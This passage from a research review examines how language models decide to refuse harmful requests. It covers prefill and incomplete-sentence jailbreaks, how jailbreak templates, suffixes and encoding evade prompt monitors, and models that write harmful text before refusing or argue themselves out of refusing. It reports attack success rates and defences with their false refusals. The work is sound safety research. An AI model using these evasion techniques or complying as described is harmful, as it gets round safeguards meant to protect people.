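Removing early attention to the prefill cut harmful content by 33 percentage points in the chat model and by 39 in the base model of the same size. The base model relied on the prefill just as heavily, although it had no safety training for the prefill to overcome. Passive conditioning can therefore explain most of the effect. Safety training mainly changes what happens once the prefill no longer influences the answer. The chat model may then refuse, while the base model's answer tends to deteriorate.

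This does not rule out active suppression in the chat model. It could have the same tendency to continue text as its base model and also a safety mechanism that the prefill suppresses. The comparison is also imperfect because only the chat model received its requests in a chat template.

### What safety training adds

To look for an additional safety effect, Kwon measured where probability went when the attention cut made compliance less likely. The measure was

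concentration = rise in probability of refusal words / fall in probability of the compliant token

Refusal words received 24% of the probability that the compliant token lost in the chat model, and 3% in the base model. But the compliant token lost only 5.6 percentage points in the chat model, compared with 17 in the base model, so refusal words gained about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model.

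Kwon interprets this as a small learned tendency to refuse. The measurement does not show whether the prefill had been suppressing that tendency or whether refusal is the chat model's next most likely response.

Kwon also looked for the pull in the MLPs early in the answer, by giving them the inputs they would have received without attention to the prefill and keeping the other activations unchanged. The compliant token lost 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, but refusal words gained only 0.26 points in the chat model. The extra pull towards refusal does not seem to come through this route, though a test on fixed text could miss an effect that builds up as the answer develops.

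Kwon also found no single attention head that controls refusal. Disabling any one of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 heads left refusals of plain harmful requests at 100%. Disabling all attention stopped the refusals, but only because the model produced gibberish. Kwon did not test individual MLP neurons, so a compact mechanism could still exist there.

### A weaker prefill

If a strong prefill overpowers the harm signal, a weaker one should let the signal affect the outcome more. Kwon's result in Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this. After a weakened prefill that acknowledged the request without agreeing to help, Kwon found a modest link between harm scores and refusals (AUC 0.63 to 0.72).

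That result comes from only 70 requests. A rough 95% confidence interval around 0.63 is 0.50 to 0.76, and the 0.72 is from the best of many layers, so it is probably inflated.

A probe trained to predict whether the model refused reached an AUC of about 0.85. No single direction exceeded 0.73, and adding the direction that separated refusals from compliance restored almost no refusals under the strong prefill. Information about the outcome therefore seems to be spread across many directions in this model, but in SmolLM2 a single direction predicted the outcome about as well as the full probe.

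Yang and colleagues found the opposite relationship in Llama-3.1-8B, where requests with higher harm scores were more likely to produce harmful answers. They used the same opening for 572 requests, and 383 led to harmful answers. Just before the answer, the harm score was 3.80 standard deviations above the harmless average for successful attacks and 3.38 for failed ones.

This may reflect how they measured success. Their classifier required clear and substantial harmful content, so a vague answer to a mildly harmful request counted as a failed attack even if the model had not refused. They also pooled three collections of requests, which may differ in severity and difficulty. So far, the evidence that a stronger harm signal helps a model resist a prefill is weak.

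The refusal score separated the outcomes more clearly. At the end of the prefill, it was 0.72 for successful attacks and 1.66 for failed ones. The prefilled opening was the same for every request, so its wording cannot explain the gap.

Wording can distort comparisons between different openings, because a low harm reading in the answer may simply reflect the words at that position. In a test by Kwon, a harm reading at the start of the answer fell from 2.80 without a prefill to 0.22 with one, and a harmless opening about a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82.

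### Why adding the harm signal is a poor defence

The harm direction can restore refusals, but Kwon tried adding it to every conversation at several layers and strengths and found no setting that worked without making the model refuse many harmless requests. At the best setting, the model refused 83% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones.

The result depended on where the signal was added. When it was added only to the answer, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it to the prompt as well raised these figures to 58% and 40%, probably because harmless requests now registered as harmful. With a stronger signal in the answer alone, the model refused 74% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones, but at still higher strengths its text broke down.

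Yang and colleagues got a much better balance by restoring the refusal score instead. They based the strength on the harm and refusal scores just before the answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, attack success on one set of requests fell from 77.3% to 0.3%, while refusals on a set of harmless requests rose only from 6.0% to 6.4%. When they used the same target for every request, refusals on the harmless set rose to 42%, close to the 40% in Kwon's steering test.

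The intact signal before the answer can therefore help determine how strongly to intervene. But if that signal reliably identifies harmful requests, a service could refuse them without steering the model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared the two options. Steering whenever a prompt detector fired reduced the success rate of one jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba-7B from 98% to 5%, and returning a fixed refusal when the same detector fired worked equally well.

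### Would larger models behave the same way?

Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, both under 4 billion parameters, and took most of the harmful requests from one dataset, AdvBench. The probe also transferred poorly to other phrasing.

In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, cutting early attention to the prefill removed the remaining harmful instructions, so the model still depended on the prefill at this size. Unlike in the earlier result, however, refusals did not increase. Nobody else appears to have repeated the attention experiment.

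Larger models remain vulnerable to prefilling. Struppek and colleagues found that robustness did not generally improve with size within a model family, and in one family of reasoning models it declined. These tests measured only the models' answers, so the mechanism behind the vulnerability could still change with scale.

One reason to expect a change is that larger models distinguish their own writing from inserted text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token when continuing their own answers and those of other models. Chat models of about 70 billion parameters were more certain when continuing their own text. Models of around 2 billion parameters, including the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed essentially no difference.

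The effect was also absent from the base models Asvin G. and Lindsey tested, so it comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A large chat model may therefore respond to a prefill differently from both its base version and a small chat model. They did not test whether recognising inserted text helps a model refuse harmful requests.

### Monitoring the prompt

A monitor that reads only the prompt gives the same result with or without a prefill. On Kwon's attacked requests, the harm probe flagged every harmful request and none of the ordinary harmless ones, but this only measures its accuracy on requests without a prefill. Kwon notes that prefills don't affect existing prompt-screening classifiers either.

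The immunity ends when an attacker changes the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last prompt token and tested them on harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates.

| Model | Plain requests detected | Same requests detected inside jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% |

The harm signal was still present in these prompts. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and in all of them the probe detected harm at the request but not at the last token. Flagging any prompt that contained a high-scoring token caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless requests that sounded alarming. A method that followed the activations across the whole request caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of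 the harmless set.

Text added after the request can also interfere with a monitor that reads activations at the end of the prompt. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that certain strings draw the model's attention to themselves and suppress the representation of the request in later tokens. Such a string leaves the activations for the earlier request unchanged, as a prefill does, but it comes before the position the monitor reads, while a prefill comes after it.

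Encoding the request can hide the harm more completely. In exploratory tests by Kwon, harm scores collapsed when the model could not decode the text. A test at three model sizes did not support Kwon's prediction that this blind spot would shrink steadily as models grew.

An attacker can also combine a changed prompt with a prefill. Yang and colleagues' defence switches on only if it detects a risk before the answer. They tested it on 100 conversations that became harmful over several turns and ended with a 500-token prefill. It never switched on in 16 of them, and 13 of those produced harmful answers. Of the other 84, one produced a harmful answer.

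Prompt monitoring is most useful when a company runs the model and controls the monitor. Struppek and colleagues point out that someone running an open model can disable external filters as well as prefill the model's answers.

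## Why do models often finish a harmful sentence before refusing?

When someone leaves a harmful sentence unfinished, chat models tend to complete it, and many then refuse in the next sentence. These models can still refuse after completing the sentence, but by then the answer already contains something harmful. Researchers have attributed the delay to the grammar of the unfinished sentence and to a lack of training examples in which a refusal starts mid-sentence.

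### Where the refusals fall

Kim and colleagues put 210 harmful questions to open chat models, most of them with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They asked each question in complete form and in unfinished forms, which ended with one of nine kinds of wording that lead into an answer. They then split each output *Y* into three parts:

*Y* = *Y*pre + *Y*term + *Y*post

*Y*term is the punctuation mark that ends the unfinished sentence. If a model writes 12 harmful tokens, a full stop and then a refusal, *Y*pre has 12 tokens and the refusal distance is 13.

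Harmful content appeared mostly before the sentence ended, and refusals mostly after it. This clustering is partly automatic, because a refusal is usually a sentence of its own and has to wait for the previous one to end. The text after the first sentence can also be much longer than the sentence itself, which leaves more places for a refusal to begin. A fairer measure would be the chance that a refusal starts at each token, given that none has started yet:

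*h*(*k*) = P(refusal starts at token *k* | no refusal before token *k*)

If sentence endings matter, *h* should be higher just after a full stop than at other tokens equally deep in the answer.

When Kim and colleagues told models not to end the sentence, the refusal distance grew substantially. This direct intervention is better evidence than the clustering, although an instruction to keep writing might also discourage refusals in general.

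An earlier workshop paper, by Kim, Park and Choi (2025), *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, counted how often a harmful answer ended in a refusal. These are the results for the more effective of its two unfinished forms:

| Model | Harmful, no refusal | Harmful, then a refusal | Share of harmful answers that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 70% | 3% | 4% |
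| Gemma-2-2B | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 32% | 21% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4% | 26% | 87% |

The base version of Llama almost never refused after starting a harmful answer, while the chat version did so in 39% of its harmful answers. Chat training therefore seems to add late refusals as well as immediate ones. A tester who only checked whether an answer contained a refusal would miss most of the harmful text from Qwen and Gemma 3.

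Late refusals are much rarer under other attacks. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted refusals by the chat version of Llama 3 8B across 800 attempts with six kinds of jailbreak. The model refused 480 times, and only two of those refusals began after the fifth token.

### How much the unfinished sentence matters

The size of the effect depends on the chat template. Without it, the chat version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 32.9% of complete questions and 57.9% of unfinished ones. With the template, the figures were 16.7% and 18.2%. The template puts marker tokens between the user's unfinished sentence and the model's answer, which may give the model a break at which it can refuse. But even with the template, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 42.4% of complete questions and 65.5% of unfinished ones.

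Kim and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if another language model gave it any score above zero, even though that model's instructions described answers scoring up to 0.2 as having no harmful content. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered the overall rates of harmful answers to 13.8% for complete questions and 25.0% for unfinished ones, but the gap remained. Human judges also found a gap when they checked Llama's answers for one form of unfinished question. They rated 24.8% of answers to complete questions as harmful, compared with 47.1% for unfinished ones.

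Two of the nine kinds of wording at the end of the prompt also made models safer than a complete question did. One of them signals that a correction is coming, and a refusal follows naturally from that.

### Training a model to refuse abruptly

If models refuse only after a sentence ends, developers could try training them to refuse sooner. Kim and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, each followed by an immediate refusal. The prompts used three kinds of unfinished wording.

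The training clearly helped with one of those three and barely changed the other two. Among the kinds of wording not included in the training, one improved and several got worse, with more harmful answers and longer refusal distances. Oddly, the model improved more on complete questions than on the unfinished ones it had trained on. Kim and colleagues think it learned to react to one distinctive phrase, and that the other phrases were too common in harmless text to serve as a warning.

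The same training made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner, but the model also gave harmful answers more often and wrote lower-quality text. Qwen often handles a harmful request by reinterpreting it as a safe one, and Kim and colleagues suggest that training it on stock refusals interfered with this.

The training may not have taught the model to refuse mid-sentence. In the example Kim and colleagues show, a label marking the start of the response separates the unfinished sentence from the refusal. A model could learn from such examples to refuse after a label without learning to break off a sentence.

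The workshop paper had reported a better result, with harmful text in about 1% of Llama's answers to each of two unfinished forms after training on unfinished prompts. It tested only those two forms, so it could not have revealed the failures that appeared with nine.

Kim and colleagues' comparison model, which they trained only on refusals of complete requests, is more informative. When requests took the more effective unfinished form, harmful answers with no refusal fell from 41% to 1% of the total, but harmful answers followed by a refusal rose from 26% to 42%. The model became much better at refusing after the harmful sentence, but still wrote that sentence in over 40% of cases.

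### Neurons tied to the end of a sentence

Kim and colleagues also looked for individual neurons in the MLPs that help end a sentence. They selected neurons whose activity correlated with sentence-ending punctuation and multiplied that activity by a fixed factor while the model generated text. Raising the factor from 0.25 to 2 made immediate refusals more common and harmful answers less common. At a factor of 4, refusals became less common and the models produced unrelated text.

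To find neurons that keep a sentence going, they then compared the neurons active when the model was told never to stop with those active when it was told to stop at any sign of harm. Amplifying the neurons specific to the first instruction increased harmful answers, but amplifying those specific to the second raised refusals only slightly.

In an example from the workshop paper, amplifying either set lengthened Qwen's harmful sentence, from 25 characters to 66 with one set and to 69 with the other. If opposite sets have the same effect on length, they are probably not separate controls for stopping and continuing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that steering never produced a truly abrupt refusal.

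### Attention heads that favour continuing or refusing

Deng and colleagues looked for a similar conflict among attention heads. They placed the opening of a compliant reply either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's turn. They call the second arrangement a continuation-triggered jailbreak, but it is a prefill because the text is in the model's turn.

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when the opening of the answer was in the user's message. When the opening was in the model's turn, the attack succeeded on 16%, 26% and 58% of requests in three test sets. In Qwen2.5-7B, moving the opening from the user's message to the model's turn raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on more than one set. As in the template tests on Llama 3.1, an unfinished sentence had much less influence when a turn boundary followed it.

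To find the heads responsible, Deng and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time from the jailbroken run into the refusing run. If *P*ref, *P*jail and *P*patch are the next-token probabilities in the refusing, jailbroken and patched runs, each head's score is

Δ = KL(*P*ref, *P*jail) − KL(*P*ref, *P*patch)

The paper treats a high score as a sign that the head matters. But a head that makes no difference would leave *P*patch equal to *P*ref, so the last term would be zero and the score would be as high as it normally gets. The paper's interpretation would make sense if the patching had gone in the other direction, from the refusing run into the jailbroken one, so the paper may misdescribe the procedure.

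Deng and colleagues then measured the effects of the chosen heads directly. When they set the output of one head in layer 27 of Llama 2 to zero, attacks succeeded more often on all three test sets. They call heads like this safety heads. Zeroing a head in layer 13, which they call a continuation head, made attacks succeed less often. Amplifying each kind of head had the opposite effect, although the benefit from safety heads levelled off at about four times their normal strength.

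Deng and colleagues also built a method that uses the opposition between the two groups to choose tokens. On one test set, it cut attack success from 58% to 10% in Llama 2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen. With randomly chosen heads, the same method cut attack success only to 53% and 67%, so the choice of heads matters.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the safety heads support recognition in Llama 2 and refusal in Qwen. They asked each model whether requests were harmful, using a version of the reply inversion test in which "Yes" means harmful. With its safety heads switched off, Llama 2 identified 51.5% of harmful requests, compared with 89.0% normally. Qwen identified 97.1% either way.

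There is good evidence that Qwen's heads do not carry recognition, but weaker evidence that they carry refusal. The weaker evidence comes from amplifying the heads to five times their normal strength, which lowered Qwen's score to 44.6%. The drop could reflect a push towards refusing, a general preference for "No" or damage to the model. Deng and colleagues tested only two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They also cut answers off at 32 tokens, so their results are better evidence of how an answer begins than of what happens when a sentence ends.

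### A model that recognised the topic as it wrote

A late refusal may also mean that the model recognised the harm late. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces such a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote one sentence of instructions and refused in the next.

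The researchers broke the activations down into features, which are patterns with a recognisable meaning, and mapped how these features contributed to each token. As Haiku solved the puzzle, separate features each pushed for some of the letters, and nothing in the map combined them into the idea of a bomb. The word first came together in the output. Recognition and the chance of refusing then developed as follows:

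| Point in the answer | What was active | What the model was likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| The word "bomb" | Two features related to harm or refusal, at about 30% and 10% of their level for a direct request | Restate the task, with no strong pull towards refusing |
| After restating the task | Features for making a bomb, at about 80% of that level | Begin a refusal about 5% of the time |
| One word later | Not reported | Avoid giving specific instructions about 30% of the time |
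| After the first ingredient | Not reported | Continue the list until the clause or sentence ended |
| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features together with "new sentence" features | Refuse |

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku had registered the topic and the request for instructions but had not connected them. To test this, they activated a feature for making a bomb as soon as the word "bomb" appeared, at ten times the strength it reached later. This could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features never raised the chance of refusal above 6%.

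The researchers also tested whether the start of a new sentence mattered by switching off the "new sentence" features. When they held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku still refused, but without the contrasting word that normally introduced the refusal. When they let attention change as well, Haiku kept complying. The sentence boundary therefore seems to act largely through attention, which their method could not trace. In a version of the example without punctuation, the answer contained no refusal.

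This evidence comes from one prompt on one model, and small changes to the puzzle made Haiku likely to refuse before giving any instructions. The map also shows only what was active, so it can't explain why a refusal didn't start.

### Early and late recognition

Haiku took several tokens to recognise the request, then refused only after the sentence ended. With a prefill like Kwon's, recognition comes before the answer begins, so the whole delay falls between recognition and refusal. A monitor that reads the prompt could catch Kwon's requests but would have had little to detect in Haiku's.

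The prompts in the study of unfinished sentences are probably closer to Kwon's, because they state the full harmful request before the unfinished part. The model may therefore recognise the harm while reading, as in the clinical test by Hauke and colleagues. Kim and colleagues describe the refusal as active but blocked by the unfinished sentence. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure harm recognition or refusal at each token.

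### Grammar or missing examples?

One explanation for the delay is that a refusal in the middle of, say, a list of ingredients would break the sentence, and models trained to predict text give broken sentences a low probability. Consistent with this, *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that in small models the advantage of refusing over complying shrinks within a sentence and can grow again when the sentence ends.

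If coherence is the cause, it should also make a model continue a refusal it has started. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found an example in Haiku. A user spelled out the word "bomb" and asked how to detect one, which is a harmless question. Haiku began to refuse, then finished the sentence by declining to give advice about creating explosives, which the user had not asked for. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence ended with "bomb detection" instead. They describe this result as preliminary.

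The other explanation is that training includes too few refusals that start partway through a sentence. This extends Qi and colleagues' argument about standard training. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* tested a remedy by training models to switch to a refusal at every position in a harmful answer. An attack that presents the request as text to complete succeeded 95% of the time on a version of Llama 3 70B with ordinary safety training, and 4% of the time after the new training. It succeeded 25% of the time after training with only one switch per example.

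More examples clearly help, but these figures measure how many answers were harmful, not where the refusals began. A model that learned to refuse from its first word would score as well as one that learned to stop mid-sentence.

Models also often leave ordinary mistakes in their own answers but fix the same mistakes when they come from someone else, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found. It links this to a shortage of words that introduce corrections in the training data. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the failure rate by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so the models already had the ability to correct the error. But this result doesn't favour missing examples over grammar as the explanation, because a correction is also the most coherent way to continue after "Wait".

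The same problem affects the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models refuse again when template tokens interrupt a harmful answer. Those tokens both end the sentence and recreate the position where refusals usually appear in training.

The two explanations also overlap. A model learns what counts as coherent from its training text, and writers usually delete their false starts. The speakers in Levelt's study, by contrast, often broke off mid-sentence. If coherence also weakens training on later tokens, as Lyu and colleagues argue, a model might learn less than expected even from a full set of examples.

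An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one copy of a model on late refusals that come only at the ends of sentences, and another on late refusals that come only in the middle. The two sets of refusals would match in number, depth and variety of wording. Researchers would then measure *h*(*k*) at both kinds of position, using prompts unlike those in training. If missing examples fully explain the pattern, each copy should refuse most readily at the kind of position it trained on. If grammar has an effect of its own, the copy trained on mid-sentence refusals should still refuse more readily when a sentence ends.

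A harmless task would show whether the delay is specific to refusals. Researchers could tell a model to stop writing a recipe as soon as it mentions sugar, and record whether it stops at that word or finishes the sentence. If it also finishes the sentence, a shortage of refusals in safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

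## Does reasoning before the answer change when the decision is made?

Many chat models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model's turn then has two parts, a chain of thought and an answer for the user, separated by marker tokens. The model takes every token of the reasoning as input when it generates the answer.

In models that answer at once, most of the effect of safety training falls on the first few tokens of the answer. A chain of thought puts a long stretch of text before those tokens. While writing it, a model may register harm that it missed in the request, or abandon a plan to comply. It may also write something that makes compliance more likely. If *r* is the reasoning, the chance of refusing request *x* is

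P(refusal | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P(refusal | *x*, *r*)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write as reasoning. Suppose a model writes cautious reasoning 60% of the time and then refuses in 95% of cases, but refuses in only 10% of cases after its other reasoning. Its overall refusal rate is 61%. A model that ignored its reasoning and refused 61% of the time would look the same to a tester who saw only the answers.

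### Does the reasoning affect the outcome?

To separate these cases, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers from each chain. A language model scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The researchers then compared how much the scores varied across all 25 answers to a request with how much they varied across the five answers from the same chain.

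| Model | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of each drop is automatic, because five answers tend to vary less than 25 do. If a model refused half the time regardless of its chain of thought, the expected figures would be about 0.49 for 25 answers and 0.43 for five. Individual requests give clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model always complied fully after two of its five chains of thought and always refused after the other three. The request and its activations were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the reasoning.

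The text of the reasoning shares control with the model's activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that the same distilled Llama model normally refused, and steered its activations away from refusal. They varied what happened to the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written without steering | Yes | 39% |
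| None | Yes | 70% |
| New, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New, written under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning made the refusal harder to change, since steering worked much better without it. Reasoning written under steering then led the model to comply in almost half of cases, even without steering. The experiment covers one model, but it shows that a chain of thought can sustain a decision after the original cause is gone.

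### When the outcome becomes fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues next looked for the point in the reasoning at which the outcome stops changing. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The decision is effectively fixed at a given sentence if all ten continuations from it lead to the same outcome. The method is close to a refusal-depth curve, but it uses the model's own text.

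They ran this on 32 requests per model, chosen because different chains of thought had led to opposite outcomes. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was usually fixed early, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it became fixed more gradually.

Opening sentences that led to different outcomes often differed very little. The model tended to refuse after an opening that described the request as something another person was asking for, and to comply after one that took up the task as its own problem. For the identity theft request, one opening of each kind averaged 0.00 and 0.98 respectively, across 15 attempts each. Another opening of the second kind scored only 0.18, so the pattern was not a strict rule.

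A distilled model learns by imitating a larger model's output, which may explain why one sentence has so much influence. DeepSeek trained this one on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, with no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training of its own. If R1's reasoning tends to end in refusal after one kind of opening and in compliance after another, the distilled model can learn to do the same without learning to weigh the request. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which also learned from R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test R1 itself, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

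OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies and rewarded it for good results. That training could explain why it decides more slowly than the distilled model, but it is also the larger of the two. The requests differed too, because each model was tested on requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. The examples for the distilled model include identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic, while those for GPT-OSS include a post arguing against surrogacy. Models may take longer to decide on borderline requests like that one.

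Outcomes seem to be settled early in GPT-OSS over a wider range of requests as well. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested it and three other open reasoning models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The identity of that token predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply in the last few positions.

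They also cut chains of thought short, sampled eight answers from each shortened version, and measured how much the answers disagreed. If a share *q* of the answers are refusals, the disagreement is 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average disagreement was already below 0.2, about the same as for a 95-to-5 split.

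This is compatible with the finding that reasoning changes outcomes. A probe can do well across thousands of requests because most of them nearly always get the same response, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests whose responses vary. When Ri and colleagues turned reasoning on and off, between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. For the rest, reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made three models more compliant overall and GPT-OSS more cautious.

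### Does the written reasoning show what drives the answer?

A chain of thought can seem to weigh refusing against complying. To test whether this affects the answer, Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. They then found places where the reasoning changed sides, and sampled 100 answers from the text just before each change and 100 from the text just after.

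Between 15% and 34% of chains of thought changed sides at least once, and 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters of them came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so some of the deliberation was real.

Text that affects the answer may still explain it poorly. The two identity theft openings mean almost the same thing, yet one led to refusal and the other to compliance, and a reader would find no reason in them for the difference. Someone who reads a chain of thought to learn when a model decided may therefore think it decided later than it did, or attribute the decision to an argument that had no effect.

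### A drop just before the answer

Researchers can measure a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes in its reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning. In several models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose gradually and then held at a level similar to safer models'. It fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff.

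Phi-4-Reasoning and the reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or no drop, and in safer models the score sometimes rose at the end, so the closing markers don't cause the drop by themselves. Shorter reasoning also made a difference. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing marker, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

In both experiments, removing the reasoning seems to have weakened whichever outcome the reasoning supported. The steering experiment used requests the model normally refused, and removing the reasoning made compliance more likely. Yin and colleagues studied models that often complied, which may explain why their result seems to contradict that one.

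To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues passed the output of each attention head at the closing tokens through the probe. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score down. Switching off about 3% of heads cut attack success to below 10%, from around 31% on one set of direct requests. The heads therefore affect the outcome, but switching them off can also change the reasoning itself, so a test confined to the closing tokens would give better evidence of a late decision.

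It is less clear whether the high score during the reasoning represents an intention to refuse, which is how Yin and colleagues interpret it. They trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harmful subject matter instead. A chain of thought about a harmful request contains a lot of that subject matter whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

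Ri and colleagues' data support this reading. They compared a model's activations on requests it went on to refuse with those on requests it went on to answer, measuring the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within each. The groups were well separated at the first token of the reasoning, much closer together in the middle, and further apart again at the end. If the activations in the middle encoded a firm intention to refuse, the groups should have been easy to tell apart there, although varied wording could also have blurred the difference. The high score may reflect something closer to the concern that Hauke and colleagues found while Gemma processed clinical requests, which appeared whether or not the model later refused.

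The proposed remedy uses the size of the drop to choose training examples. If *I* is the highest refusal score during the reasoning and *I*′ the score at the end, each example gets the score

MS = *I* − *I*′

Yin and colleagues trained two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Attack success on direct requests fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on the full set lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%, but reduced general knowledge slightly more. A small amount of training therefore fixed most of the failure, as we would expect if the models already recognise the harm. The benchmarks they list do not include harmless requests that sound harmful, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

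### A drop at the first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the trouble at the other end of the reasoning. They compared three distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They derived refusal directions from the chat models and measured how strongly the activations of both kinds of model pointed along them. The measure at token *t*, averaged over *L* layers, was

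*S*ₜ = (1/*L*) Σ *h*(ℓ, *t*) · *v*(ℓ)

where *h* is the activation and *v* the refusal direction at layer ℓ. While the models read harmful requests, the reasoning models stayed fairly close to their chat counterparts. At the first token each model wrote, the chat models kept a strong refusal signal and the reasoning models' signal dropped sharply. The gap widened in all three pairs, but by very different amounts. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the signals, it grew by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair and by 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

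At that position, a chat model is beginning its refusal, while a reasoning model is beginning to reason, nearly always with "Okay" or "Alright". The reasoning model starts this way even when it later refuses, and the distilled Llama model's signal also dropped on harmless requests. The drop may therefore be a normal part of starting to reason, and it cannot be enough to cause compliance.

Changing the first token of the reasoning nevertheless had a large effect. Starting with the word "Safety" cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding the refusal direction at that one token cut the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%, respectively. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better.

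Yang, Yu and colleagues then trained an artificial token for this position by adjusting only the list of numbers that represents it. Attack success fell to 2.2% and 4.8%. Training the same kind of token for the front of the request did not help, so the token's position matters. With the artificial token, the models also wrongly refused harmless requests more often. The rate rose from 5.2% to 11.6% for Llama and from 13.2% to 37.2% for Qwen. The token protected less well against jailbreaks that disguise the request.

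### Can both be right?

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why one finds a high refusal score through most of the reasoning and the other finds an early collapse. Differences between models can't explain it, because both studies examined the distilled Llama and Qwen models. If Yin and colleagues' probe responds partly to harmful subject matter, its score could recover as the model discusses the request, even while the signal along the chat models' refusal directions stays weak. Yin and colleagues also rescaled every request and chain of thought to run from 0 to 100, so a dip lasting one token would hardly show.

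So the two are compatible as descriptions. The refusal signal may fall when the reasoning starts, harm recognition may stay high during the reasoning, and the readiness to refuse may fall again when the reasoning ends.

These findings conflict only if each is supposed to identify the only place where safety fails. An intervention at the first token changes all the reasoning that follows, which in turn changes the model's state at the closing tokens. Its success shows that the beginning has influence, but doesn't rule out that the end does too. The resampling results suggest that for many requests the decision is made much earlier and the closing tokens only pass it on.

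A direct test would leave a finished chain of thought that leads to compliance unchanged and switch off the suppressing heads only at the closing tokens. If refusals return, the model can still change its decision at that point. If they don't, the late drop is probably a consequence of what the model has already written. The test should also include harmless requests.

### Stating the harm and acting anyway

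In some chains of thought, a model writes that it should refuse and then argues itself out of refusing. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning, puts this in a separate category from reasoning that recasts the request as harmless. Something similar happens when models act on a computer, where the final step may be irreversible.

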